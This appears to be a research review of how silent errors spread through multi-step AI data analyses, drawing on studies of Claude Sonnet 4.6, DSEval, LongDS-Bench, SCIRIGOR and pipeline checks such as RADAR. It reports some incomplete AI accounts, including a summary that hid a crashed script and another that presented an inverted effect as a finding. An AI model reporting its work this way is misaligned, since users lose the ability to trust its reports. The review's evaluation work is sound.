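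The researchers did 27 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, three for each combination of three tasks and three modes. In nine runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan the researchers had written. The modes were Chat, in which the model can't run scripts on its own; Code, in which it runs them on the user's computer; and Cowork, in which it also chooses the programming language and the approach. Of the 18 runs that involved an analysis, 17 produced results.

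The first outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The analysis used Cox regression, a method for studying the time until an event, whose main result is a hazard ratio. The published ratio of 1.434 means that, at any given time, an eye that could read five more letters at the start was about 43 per cent more likely to reach 70 letters.

Wu and colleagues also report the model's concordance, which in this context measures how well a statistical model fits. It is the share of comparable pairs of eyes that the model puts in the right order, with 0.5 expected by chance. It has nothing to do with whether an output matches a human analysis. These are results for the first outcome from the published analysis and some of the runs:

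| Analysis | Eyes | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Own plan: two Chat and three Code runs | 5,794 | about 1.44 | 0.749 |
| Own plan: Cowork, least specific plan | 5,978 | 1.427 | – |
| Own plan: Cowork, most detailed plan | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Supplied plan: most accurate Code run | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
| Supplied plan: one Chat run | 5,978 | 1.219 | – |
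| Supplied plan: one Cowork run | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |

#### The missing eyes

Seven of the nine runs with the model's own plan included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. In all six Chat and Code runs, the cause was a strict inequality, as when code selects values "below" a limit but the study's definition says "at or below". The repeated runs made the same mistake, so their agreement was not evidence that the number was right.

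The loss had little effect on the main estimates. Five of these runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, or about 1.44 for five letters (1.075⁵), and their concordance matched the published value. The median times to each outcome were nearly identical in all 17 completed runs, regardless of how many eyes they used. Only 3 per cent of the eyes were missing, and unlike the missing group in the worked example, they evidently had no special influence on the result.

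Reporting the effect per single letter caused a separate problem, because eye researchers usually report it per five letters. The figure is arithmetically correct, but a reader who assumed the usual scale would take the five-letter effect to be 7.5 per cent instead of about 43 per cent.

#### The variable that should have stayed out

The supplied plan said not to include the number of injections an eye had received in the Cox regression, and explained why. According to Wu and colleagues, every run that divided the follow-up into time intervals, as the plan required, included the variable anyway. One Chat run produced a hazard ratio of 1.219. Wu and colleagues describe this as a bias of −15 per cent, but the effect on the interpretation is larger, because the apparent advantage of better starting vision fell by about half, from 43 to 22 per cent.

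The variable didn't always have this effect. Four of the eight completed runs with the supplied plan still had a hazard ratio between 1.43 and 1.44, perhaps because the variable entered those models in a form that carried little information. A hazard ratio that looked correct therefore didn't show that the code had followed the plan.

Supplying a plan did help with selecting eyes, since seven of these eight runs had the right number. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models follow a plan's instructions to include things more reliably than its instructions to leave things out. These results fit that suggestion well, but they come from one plan with one important exclusion.

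#### The intervals and the inverted effect

One Cowork run accumulated several errors. It used Python instead of the original analysis's R and divided the follow-up into too many intervals. The data had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.

Dividing the follow-up into shorter intervals should be harmless, because only one row represents each eye at any moment. But a calculation that treats every row as a separate eye can give a different concordance, which is probably what happened here. Wu and colleagues say nobody could have detected the problem from the model's output alone. Comparing row counts would have revealed it. As with the perfect line in the worked example, the mistake made the fit look better, so an analyst who picked the model with the higher concordance would have picked the wrong one.

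The same run also reversed the direction of an effect for the second outcome, how long an eye kept its vision at 70 letters or better. In its results, eyes with better vision at the start stayed at that level for less time, but the published analysis shows the opposite. The written summary described the reversed result as paradoxical and presented it as a finding.

Nearly all the summaries reported the numbers in their logs accurately. That is normally a strength, but it also means that errors in the analysis carry over into the summary. Of the 17 summaries, Wu and colleagues rated eight as fully satisfactory, seven as having minor issues and two as containing clinically meaningful errors. One of those two was the summary with the inverted effect, and the other declared one drug better than another for the first outcome, where the original study had found no difference. In that second run,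 the hazard ratio for starting vision was nearly correct, at 1.427, so a report can contain one good estimate and still be wrong elsewhere.

The model may have had access to enough information to catch some of these errors. When the researchers asked it about the published study in separate sessions without the data, it gave the study's figures of 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of a web search. But in its own analyses it reported 5,794 eyes and biased hazard ratios without noting the difference.

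#### Good plans and bad code

The two best plans led to some of the worst analyses. One Chat plan correctly called for entering starting vision in the regression as a number, in steps of five letters, and leaving out the injection count. The script instead treated vision as categories and crashed. The summary reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The most detailed Cowork plan also excluded the injection count, but the code included it, which lowered the hazard ratio to 1.329. The least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes.

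Wu and colleagues don't claim that better planning never helps, since nine plans are too few to show that. But their result agrees with *SANA*, in which agents often failed to follow even an ideal plan. A person who approves a sensible plan therefore still knows little about the code, and needs to read the regression formula itself.

The study is also limited to one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned, so it probably understates the problems raw data would cause. The published analysis is an imperfect standard too. Wu and colleagues found that it violated an assumption of Cox regression for several variables and didn't account for some patients contributing more than one eye. A run that reproduced the published value of 1.434 therefore reproduced any error in it.

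### How often errors reach later steps

Estimates of the frequency of inherited errors vary widely. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on building large business data pipelines. For GPT-5, calculation errors that came from an earlier layer of the pipeline were about three times as common as errors that arose in the step itself. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) attributed only 8.7 per cent of errors to a model's use of a flawed earlier output, and in most of those cases the code for the new step was correct.

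The structure of the tasks probably explains much of this gap. The pipelines GPT-5 had to build from scratch average about 37 tables in three layers. One mistake in the first layer can spoil many later tables, and each of those counts as another error. The second benchmark counts inherited errors only in multi-part questions, which have fewer later steps to affect. A high share of inherited errors may therefore come from a few original mistakes.

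*RITE* (2026) planted silent errors in the information that shopping agents received from their tools. Some of these errors did not change the final output. Errors did the most damage when they occurred early in the task or concerned a category, such as a product type that was too broad. They did less damage when they put a number in the wrong range. Shopping differs from data analysis, but a wrong category can do similar damage in an analysis because it determines which rows every later calculation uses.

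## At which step do errors begin, and how are inherited errors told apart from new ones?

Errors often begin when a model selects and transforms the data. In *SCIRIGOR*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest failure in each of 936 flawed analyses and found that 48.2 per cent first failed at this stage. Later stages also fail often, but this count misses many of those failures because it includes only the first in each run. An evaluator can tell an inherited error from a new one by rerunning the step with the correct data. Many studies instead have a language model read the record of a run and name the cause. This takes fewer resources, but the model often picks the wrong step.

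### Scoring each step twice

The test gives each step two scores, one when it starts from the reference state and one when it starts from the model's own earlier outputs. The average difference is the cost of inherited errors:

cost = score from the reference state − score from the model's own outputs

In the New Brunswick pipeline, for example, concordance was lowest at steps 2 and 3, but a wrong `step3.csv` could come from either script. Someone could find out which by running the model's step 3 script on the human analyst's `step2.csv`. There are four possible outcomes:

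| From the reference state | From the model's own outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The step is correct, and no earlier mistake affects its result |
| Right | Wrong | Inherited error |
| Wrong | Wrong | New error, perhaps with an inherited one as well |
| Wrong | Right | Two mistakes cancel, or the step depends on a quirk of the model's own data |

For example, the model's table might store a rate column as text. A step 4 script that converts "25%" into a number works on that table but may crash on the reference table, which already contains numbers. Such cases lower the average measured effect of inherited errors, so it is better to count the four outcomes separately.

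With a finished script, only the input changes between the two runs. An agent writes new code each time, so its two scores also reflect any change in its behaviour, such as when it might detect and repair an incorrect table.

A method that takes less work is to compare steps that happened to receive correct inputs with steps that received wrong ones. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) does this for a pipeline that sorts comments from peer reviews and then settles disagreements, and reports a penalty of 16 percentage points for flawed inputs. According to the paper, inherited errors don't explain the whole penalty, since later errors were more common for some reviewed papers than for others. A difficult paper can cause separate mistakes at both steps. Rerunning the same case with correct data avoids this problem because the difficulty stays the same.

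Flawed inputs were also rare in that pipeline. They accounted for only 16 per cent of later errors on one route and 3 per cent on the other, so most later errors were not inherited, despite the large penalty for each flawed input.

The two-score test also needs a reference that fits the model's earlier choices. *MetaRigor* (2026) compares systems that carry out meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. It scores the search for studies separately, because systems that included different studies would be hard to score against a shared reference at later stages. The same problem arises in data analysis when ambiguous instructions allow more than one defensible table.

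### The test on GPT-3.5

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Data Science Agents*, ran an early form of this test, called DSEval, on coding assistants built on GPT-3.5, a model far behind current ones. In two of its collections, some problems use a variable or detail from an earlier one. One collection, Exercise, has 187 problems from pandas tutorials, and the other, Kaggle, has 396 harder problems about datasets from the Kaggle website. By default, the evaluator restores the correct session before each problem, but in a second setting the assistant's mistakes stay in the session.

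An assistant called Jupyter-AI solved 78.6 per cent of the Exercise problems when each started from a correct session, but only 55.1 per cent when its earlier mistakes stayed in the session. Another assistant, CoML, scored 78.6 per cent in both settings. An evaluator who always restored the correct session before each problem would have rated the two as equal.

Jupyter-AI and CoML used the same model, so the difference between them comes from the software around it. Jupyter-AI gives the model only the history of earlier exchanges. CoML also describes the variables currently in memory and tries to repair code that crashes.

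Zhang and colleagues then varied what CoML put in the prompt. These are its pass rates on the Kaggle problems, in per cent:

| Information besides the request | Correct session | Own mistakes remain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Code history | 53.8 | 40.4 | 13.4 |
| Variable descriptions | 52.3 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Code history, then variable descriptions | 61.4 | 52.5 | 8.9 |
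| Variable descriptions, then code history | 59.8 | 56.8 | 3.0 |

Code history and variable descriptions were about equally useful when the session was correct. When mistakes remained, the model did much worse with code history alone, likely because code shows what an earlier step was meant to do, while variable descriptions show what it produced. If the earlier code crashed before creating a column, a model that sees only the code may still try to use that column.

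There may be a second reason. A session includes the executed code as well as the data, so restoring it probably also gives the model correct code to imitate. If so, part of the 13.4-point loss comes from worse code examples and would occur even if the data were right.

With variable descriptions, almost half the problems failed, yet leaving those failures in the session lowered the score by less than one point. So most of them evidently did no lasting damage. Some are formatting mistakes, such as printing an answer instead of returning it, which leave the tables unchanged. Failures would probably do more harm in the New Brunswick pipeline, because each table there feeds the next.

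The Exercise results also limit how much weight the table can bear. On those problems, CoML lost 0.6 points with code history alone and 2.2 points with variable descriptions alone, while Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs could differ by up to 2 points. Since CoML lost little with only the code history, Jupyter-AI's large loss on the same problems probably has another cause, such as its inability to recover from crashes.

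Still, the results favour passing on both a description of the actual data and the code that produced it. That combination had the highest pass rate when mistakes remained, at 56.8 per cent. In stepwise generation, the prompt for step 3 could therefore include the step 2 script and the columns, types and number of rows of the actual `step2.csv`. But the columns, types and row count would not reveal wrong reappointment flags.

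#### Unwanted changes to earlier data

DSEval also checks whether a step changes existing data without being asked. In one example, the user asks which decade was the most dangerous to live in the United States. The code finds the answer by adding a column of total crimes to the original table. The answer can be right, but a later step that adds up all the numeric columns would count every crime twice.

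These changes were uncommon, and ignoring them raised CoML's pass rate on Kaggle only from 59.8 to 61.1 per cent. But restoring the correct session also removes the extra column before the next problem, so the damage would never show up in the reference-state score alone. An evaluator therefore needs to check the new output and also compare the existing tables before and after each step.

### Missing results and inherited errors

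A step can also fail because an earlier result is no longer available. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, separated this from inheriting a wrong result. They gave agents chains of simple steps with known answers and limited how many earlier answers the agents could see. In one task, each of 64 steps adds a new number to two earlier answers and keeps the last four digits. The researchers sorted the errors into three types:

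- a computation error, when the agent has the right inputs but gets the wrong result;
- a state-supply error, when an earlier answer that the step needs is unavailable;
- a cascade error, which is an inherited error.

The researchers first checked whether the models could do the arithmetic with every earlier answer in view. Three of the four made no mistakes, but GPT-4.1 Mini got only 4 per cent of the sums right, so they left it out of the memory tests on this task.

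In one run, the agent could see only its 12 most recent answers, although a step could require any of the last 16. It made its first mistake at step 14, the first step that needed an answer it could no longer see. Over the whole run, 19 steps failed because an answer they needed was missing. Another 26, more than half the failures, calculated correctly but used a wrong earlier answer. There were no independent computation errors.

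Mehrotra and colleagues also scored each answer against both the true answer and the answer that would follow from the agent's own earlier results. In one condition, the memory held 20 answers and dropped the least recently used one. In that condition, 44 per cent of the answers were correct, but 90 per cent followed correctly from the agent's earlier results. Over 64 steps, about six new mistakes led to about 36 wrong answers.

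The same scoring would work for data analysis. An evaluator could run the human analyst's step 3 code on the model's `step2.csv` and compare the output with the model's `step3.csv`. If the two match, step 3 added no new error, even if the table is wrong. This check complements running the model's code on the correct data, and it doesn't require running the model again.

To confirm that missing information caused the failures, the researchers used a task in which the agent stores and recalls values. When it had to recall a value it could no longer see, it was right 11 per cent of the time. Adding the missing value to the prompt raised this to 100 per cent. Adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered it to zero, so the improvement did not come from the extra text itself.

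The damage spread further when later steps used the result. With half of the 16 relevant answers visible, accuracy was 77 per cent in the recall task, where no later step uses a recalled value. Accuracy in the addition task was 16 per cent, below the 36 per cent expected from missing answers alone.

These tasks show clearly how errors spread, but they are a poor guide to how often errors spread in work with tables. A wrong number almost always changes a sum. When the researchers had agents find the maximum, a missing value often made no difference because another value was larger. Data analysis includes both kinds of operation, as the worked slope example showed.

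### Accuracy over a long analysis

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 real analyses adapted from public notebooks, with about 33 requests each. The data and variables stay in memory between requests, and every request has its own reference answer. On average, a request depends directly on about three earlier ones, and the most distant of these is 11 requests back.

The requests often change the analysis itself. The table gives an example of each type, with the average accuracy of the five models tested:

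| Type | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Define very active users as those with at least 10 sessions | 44.4% |
| Update | Use 20 sessions as the limit from now on | 32.2% |
| Counterfactual | Recalculate this one result with a limit of 5 | 28.5% |
| Rollback | Return to the first definition and recalculate | 22.2% |

The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4 averaged 43.5 per cent. None of the five is among today's leading models. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of an analysis.

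Inherited errors explain only part of this fall. Later requests can depend on more earlier work, and some require returning to a much older version of the analysis. Xu and colleagues did not run the later requests from the correct state, so their data can't separate the difficulty of a request from the effect of earlier mistakes. The agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in the analysis, which may have given them fewer chances to notice an old mistake.

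The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to classify 3,207 wrong answers by examining them alongside the code and the reference solution. Codex labelled an answer a cascade error if the tested agent handled the current request correctly but used wrong intermediate data from an earlier one. Two other labels cover long analyses. A state management error means that the tested agent used the wrong version of the analysis, such as the old limit after an update. A context memory error means that it failed to recall or use something from earlier in the conversation.

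Cascade, state management and context memory errors together made up from 52 per cent of failures, for GPT-5.4, to 69 per cent, for Kimi K2.6. Cascade errors were the most common of the three, so they must have made up at least 17 per cent of failures overall. State management errors were also common, while context memory errors were less frequent. Most of the remaining failures were coding, planning and reasoning mistakes.

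The rule probably leaves out some inherited errors. If an agent uses a wrong table and also makes a new mistake, it has not handled the request correctly, so its answer gets another label. The share of cascade errors therefore includes only failures that inherited data explains on its own.

#### Clearing the memory partway through

Xu and colleagues also tried clearing GPT-5.4's variables once during each analysis while keeping the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild its data. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in analyses that had been going badly or moderately well, and fell substantially in those that had been going well. They conclude that clearing the variables can remove bad data but also destroys good data.

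This is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern. The researchers grouped the analyses by their accuracy in the run without a reset. Some in the lowest group will have had an unlucky run and would do better on a second attempt even without a reset, while some in the highest group would do worse. A second set of runs without a reset would show how much of the change was due to chance. Restoring the correct variables instead of clearing them would directly measure how much inherited errors reduce accuracy.

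### Which stage fails first

Liu and colleagues used programs for most of their checks instead of asking a model to name the cause of an error. Their benchmark has 100 cases from 27 published articles. In each case, an agent receives a question and data ready for analysis, and produces a script, numerical results, a plot and written claims. The evaluator runs the script, records which data it uses, recalculates the results and checks the plot and claims against them. A run succeeds only if correct data, results and a plot support every required claim.

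The best set-up, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, succeeded in 18 of 100 cases. Across ten complete sets of 100 runs, 936 runs failed. Of these, 48.2 per cent first failed at data selection or transformation, 30.1 per cent at execution or the required output format, 11.9 per cent at calculating results, and 9.8 per cent at the plot, the claims or the record of sources.

A run can only have its first failure at the plot if every earlier stage was correct, so these shares make the late stages look safer than they are. The table converts the shares into numbers of runs and shows how often each stage failed when no earlier stage had.

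| Stage | Runs with no earlier failure | First failed here | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution and output format | 1,000 | 282 | 28% |
| Data selection or transformation | 718 | 451 | 63% |
| Calculation of results | 267 | 111 | 42% |
| Plot, claims or record of sources | 156 | 92 | 59% |

Data selection and transformation is still the weakest stage, but only by a small margin. Of the 156 runs that reached correct results, more than half went wrong in presenting or documenting them.

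The execution failures come mainly from weaker models and lower reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran every script successfully at their two higher effort settings. Among the flawed runs whose scripts executed, 69 per cent first failed at data selection or transformation, which is striking because people had already prepared the data. Sourati and colleagues likewise found that choosing the wrong slice of data was the most common cause of wrong values.

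Some of these failures may be defensible choices. The checks accept several methods for each case, and experts review methods that the benchmark doesn't already allow, but an open question can have more good answers than the benchmark's designers expect. The cases also come from only 27 articles, so a model that misunderstands one dataset may fail several cases.

In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) found that first errors were even more concentrated at the start of a run. They recorded agents working on scientific tasks in areas such as drug discovery and genomics. Of 116 runs with at least one recorded error, 68.1 per cent had their first error at the first tool call. Bansal and Balaji suggest that monitoring this call could prevent most failures.

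The evidence doesn't fully support that suggestion. Bansal and Balaji note that the first real action in their set-up is usually a tool call, which partly explains the figure. Half of the runs by the leading models also had at most two steps. And the system detected errors from error messages and phrases such as "let me correct", so it would miss a wrong table that looked normal.

The number of recorded errors also had little relation to whether a run succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08, but their success rates were similar, at 84 and 89 per cent. The 68.1 per cent figure therefore mainly describes where agents first encounter visible problems, from which they often recover. SCIRIGOR is better evidence about where wrong results begin because it compares the data and calculations with a reference.

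### Plots and claims that agree with wrong results

An analyst might try to find mistakes by checking whether the plot and the written claims match the numbers. In SCIRIGOR, this check rarely separated right results from wrong ones:

| Check | Passed when results were right | Passed when results were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plot agrees with results | 97.3% | 82.2% |
| Claims agree with results | 91.8% | 91.0% |

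About 51 per cent of the runs that executed had correct results. The share rises only to about 55 per cent among runs whose plot agreed with the results, and agreement between the claims and the results hardly changes it. The plot and the claims use the same numbers as the results, so they inherit the same mistakes.

When the plot didn't match the results, the results were right in only about one run in seven, so a mismatch is worth investigating. A match is only weak evidence that the results are right.

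A correct claim can also rest on a flawed analysis. In one SCIRIGOR case, an agent estimates how extreme heat affects the workload of food-delivery workers. The regression gives an estimate and two confidence limits on a logarithmic scale, and the agent has to convert all three into percentages. If it converts only the estimate, it can still report the correct increase of 18.0 per cent, but the saved limits and the uncertainty band on the plot will be wrong.

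### How reliable a model's labels are

Finding the cause of a failure is harder than recognising a wrong answer. In LongDS-Bench, one model's judgements of whether answers were correct agreed with people's in 93 per cent of 450 cases. Codex's labels for the type of error matched those that people assigned without seeing Codex's in 81.5 per cent of 200 cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.86 for the correctness judgements and 0.75 for the error types.

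Labels for rare types of error were less reliable. On a measure that gives every type equal weight, the blind labels scored only 0.62 out of 1. In a different sample, where people could see Codex's label and its evidence, agreement was higher, at 89 per cent. Seeing the label may have influenced them, so the blind comparison is the better test. The LongDS-Bench figures are good enough to show that inherited errors are common, but small differences between models mean little.

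Identifying the exact step is harder still. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. A judge working from a transcript has to guess what would have happened if a given step had been correct.

Older language-model judges were very poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of one set of failed team runs, but the right step in only 6.9 per cent. The method in *FALAT* (2026), which searches the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0 per cent of automatically generated runs and 29.1 per cent of hand-crafted ones. The paper also found that using larger models was not enough to solve the problem reliably.

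Using several judges helps identify doubtful cases. For *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each judged which step caused the failure in 1,496 runs. All three agreed in 51 per cent of runs, and two of the three agreed in another 23 per cent. The researchers reviewed the remaining 26 per cent by hand. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, though, because they can share a misunderstanding. The same weakness affects the annotations by Bansal and Balaji, who have so far compared two models with each other and plan to add human labels later.

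*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can tell from a step's output alone whether the step helped or harmed the analysis. A step can meet its requirements and still misdirect later steps, or violate them and still lead to the right answer. This is a good argument when only the final answer matters, but not when people will reuse the intermediate tables.

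A judge also finds the original cause of a failure more often when it knows which steps use which outputs. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this on business workflows that included data analysis, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o identified the original cause in 72 per cent of cases when the system followed the links between steps, and in 38 per cent when it didn't. Two human experts agreed with each other about where a failure began 81 per cent of the time.

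Guo and colleagues report that 63 per cent of failed steps inherited their failure. However, their system labels a badly scoring step as inherited whenever a step that feeds it also scored badly, even if the later step contains a new mistake. The judge also scores most steps on the input they received, so a correct regression on a wrong table might not count as a failure. The figure can't be compared directly with the shares from LongDS-Bench.

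In the same study, Guo and colleagues combined a model's label with the reference-state test. In 30 failed runs, they replaced the output of the suspected step with the correct one and scored the later steps again. The scores improved in 26 runs. Because the judge scored the later steps itself, part of the improvement may come from its inputs looking better. In data analysis, an evaluator could avoid that problem by running the later code on the corrected table and comparing the new numbers with the reference.

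## Which checks between steps catch errors?

Simple rules about the data can catch many silent errors, particularly when a step loses or repeats rows, but they help much less when a step selects the wrong data. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations as it works. RADAR made 289 silent errors in 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for an earlier system, and more than half of the 289 came from selecting the wrong data. Having another model review the work helps less, and agents often ignore a warning unless software also withholds the suspect result.

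The table lists five kinds of check, from the simplest to the most demanding, with examples from the New Brunswick pipeline.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | A misspelled column name | Any error without a message |
| Columns and types | A rate stored as "25%" | A rate based on too few appointments |
| Row counts and unique keys | A merge that repeats rows | A group-by that drops one organisation |
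| Preserved totals | Appointments lost or counted twice | A wrong reappointment flag |
| Comparison with the question | A filter for the wrong years | A mistake that the reviewer shares |

Python reports a crash by itself. For the other four checks, someone has to decide what a correct result looks like.

### Columns and types

*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes the usual rules for checking data, which engineers call data unit tests. A test may require a column to have few missing cells, unique values, or values within a range. For `step3.csv`, a test could require every rate to be a number between 0 and 1.

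Rules for checking data between steps are hard to make strict enough without causing false alarms. In the paper's example of a travel company, software derives the rules from a sample of bookings. The rules reject a later batch because it contains the location "GER" and a rare guest category, although both are valid. But they accept a batch in which a completed booking has no email address, which crashes the program that emails discounts to customers.

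PrismaDV reads the code of the next step and writes tests for what that code needs. Its F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses, were higher than those of other methods by more than 20 points on one benchmark and more than 26 on another. In the New Brunswick pipeline, it could infer from the regression code that the rate must be a number. It probably couldn't infer that the blank organisations belong in the table, because the regression also runs without them.

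Language models can also write rules from the data alone. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), the rules found 87 per cent of errors on average, but only 58 per cent for one type that takes several forms. When the researchers kept only rules that raised no false alarms, these still covered at least half of the bad rows in four of five new datasets. But many generated rules are redundant. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote 25 tests for football data, of which nine added useful coverage, four were duplicates and twelve added nothing.

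#### Contracts between stages

ADP-MA, the system in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, gives each step a contract. The contract lists the input columns and their types, the columns the step must add, keep or remove, and any limits on their values. It also specifies whether the output should have fewer rows than the input, more rows, or the same number. A planning model writes the contract, and the coding model receives it in its prompt. If the output breaks the contract, the system records which column caused the problem so the model can correct it.

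The code for each step must also be a Python function with a name that begins with `stage_`, such as `stage_aggregate`. The system looks for this function, runs it on the input table and passes its output to the next step. If a model writes an ordinary script instead, the system has no function to run, which is one reason GPT-4o crashed so often on KramaBench. The table shows the percentage of tasks that crashed on KramaBench, hard data-science tasks from DA-Code, and database questions from AgentBench.

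| Model | KramaBench | DA-Code | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 21.2 | 11.7 |

GPT-4o often replaced the supplied function with its own script. After an error, it tended to rewrite everything and lose the required structure again, while DeepSeek-3.2 made small corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with the structure on two benchmarks but crashed on almost a third of KramaBench tasks, so a model that follows the structure on one kind of task may not follow it on another. The paper counts every crash as a failure to follow the structure, so some of the crashes may have been ordinary bugs.

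### Row counts and unique keys

In the slope example, a rule that organisation names must be unique in the budget table would catch the repeated entry for B before the merge. A contract requiring the same number of rows after the merge as before would catch it afterwards, because the merge increased the number of rows from 24 to 28.

ADP-MA also has a monitor that compares row counts without calling a model. It warns when a step reduces the row count by at least 30 per cent or increases it by at least 500 per cent, and it treats a loss of 90 per cent as critical. It also warns when the share of missing values rises by 20 percentage points.

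ADP-MA's monitor caught an error in an astronomy task with three files of 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no header row, so the code used the first row of data as column names. It then merged the tables on the wrong columns, which produced 260 times as many rows as it should have but no error message. ADP-MA tests code on small samples before running it on all the data, and the monitor detected the problem on a 100-row sample. The next attempt read the files correctly.

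Fixed thresholds catch errors of this size but miss smaller ones. Duplicating B adds only 17 per cent to the number of rows, and dropping the blank organisations from the real New Brunswick data would remove 1.5 per cent of the records, so neither would trigger a warning. Step 3 would exceed the critical threshold even when it works correctly, because it turns 3,718 appointments into about 200 rows, a drop of roughly 95 per cent.

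A contract avoids that false alarm by specifying that step 3 should produce fewer rows. But in the slope example, the correct table with four groups and the wrong one with three both have fewer rows, so both would pass.

### Totals that must stay the same

An aggregation changes the number of rows, but it shouldn't change the number of appointments that they represent. Step 2 of the slope example delivers 24 appointments, so the `total_appointments` column in step 3 has to add up to 24. One line of code can check this:

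```python
assert step3["total_appointments"].sum() == len(step2)
```

If the numbers differ, Python stops, and the silent error becomes an explicit failure. These are the totals for the mistakes in the slope example:

| What goes wrong | Total appointments | Does the total reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | – |
| Missing name dropped | 12 | yes |
| B duplicated after step 2 | 28 | yes |
| C lost | 18 | yes |
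| Missing name dropped and B duplicated after step 2 | 16 | yes |
| Two wrong reappointment flags | 24 | no |

The check catches the loss of C, which left the slope unchanged. It can't detect wrong flags or an appointment that a script assigns to the wrong organisation. It would also miss a merge that loses four appointments and duplicates four others.

If the merge duplicates B before step 2, `step2.csv` already has 28 rows, so the totals of steps 2 and 3 agree despite the error. Comparing every later table with the raw files would reveal it.

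When the analyst wants to leave records out, the script can report how many it excluded. The check is then whether the 12 records kept and the 12 excluded add up to 24.

#### When a check fails

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested a similar rule on counts from web services. If N is the number of records that meet a condition, then for any two conditions A and B

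N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Agents built on seven open models had to count the records in a catalogue of 400 that met two or three conditions. The researchers made the service return wrong counts without an error message, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. Their software sent the extra queries for the check and handled a failed check in different ways. The results are averages, in per cent:

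| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a faulty service | Correct answers with a working service |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 84.9 |
| Warn the agent | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 83.5 |
| Withhold the count | 1.7 | 84.9 |

The warning lowered the agents' stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but most of them still gave the wrong number. Allowing them to leave the question open helped some models far more than others, and the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across models. Withholding the count worked for all of them. It also reduced wrong answers from 70.2 to 0.5 per cent in three newer models from the GPT-5.6 family.

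Dip and colleagues also gave the results of the extra queries to a language model acting as a judge. It flagged 82.4 per cent of faulty runs, but also 13.9 per cent of runs without a fault.

Withholding a count prevents a wrong answer but rarely leads to the right one. When a quarter of the tasks had a fault, the agents answered 67 per cent of all tasks, and 3.3 per cent of those answers were wrong. In a pipeline, withholding is worth the lost answers because a missing table is easier to notice than a wrong one. The agents in this study couldn't look at the records, so an agent with the raw CSV files might recover the right answer more often.

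Missing values complicate the rule. In SQL, a missing organisation satisfies neither "is A" nor "is not A". In the slope example, the two counts would be 2 and 10, which add up to 12 instead of 24. The software would withhold the count for A even though it is correct, but the mismatch would also reveal the 12 appointments without an organisation.

### How RADAR checks an agent's operations

Yan and colleagues first examined the errors of DS-STAR, an agent system in which one model reviews the work of others. They ran it on all of KramaBench, DA-Code and DABstep. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405, or 70 per cent, returned a wrong result that looked normal. The number of these silent errors may be higher, because the audit leaves out results that earned partial credit.

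One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged the tables without a key, which paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table with 25 rows instead of five.

RADAR makes such choices visible by requiring the agent to work through eight types of operation:

| Operation | Purpose | What RADAR records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Find relevant files | File paths |
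| Bash | Inspect files with system commands | Output and whether the command succeeded |
| Scan | Load a table | Origin, columns, number of rows and a preview |
| UnionScan | Stack several files | The source of the rows and details of the new table |
| Probe | Inspect columns | Frequency of values, ranges and share missing |
| Query | Run SQL | Columns, number of rows and visible records |
| Python | Run other code | Values, printed output and files |
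| Answer | Submit the result | Type of result and required files |

For the New Brunswick data, an agent could stack the yearly files with UnionScan, inspect the organisation column with Probe and count the appointments with Query. A Query must name its input tables. Before running the SQL, RADAR compares the query with what earlier operations found in those tables.

#### When RADAR rejects a filter

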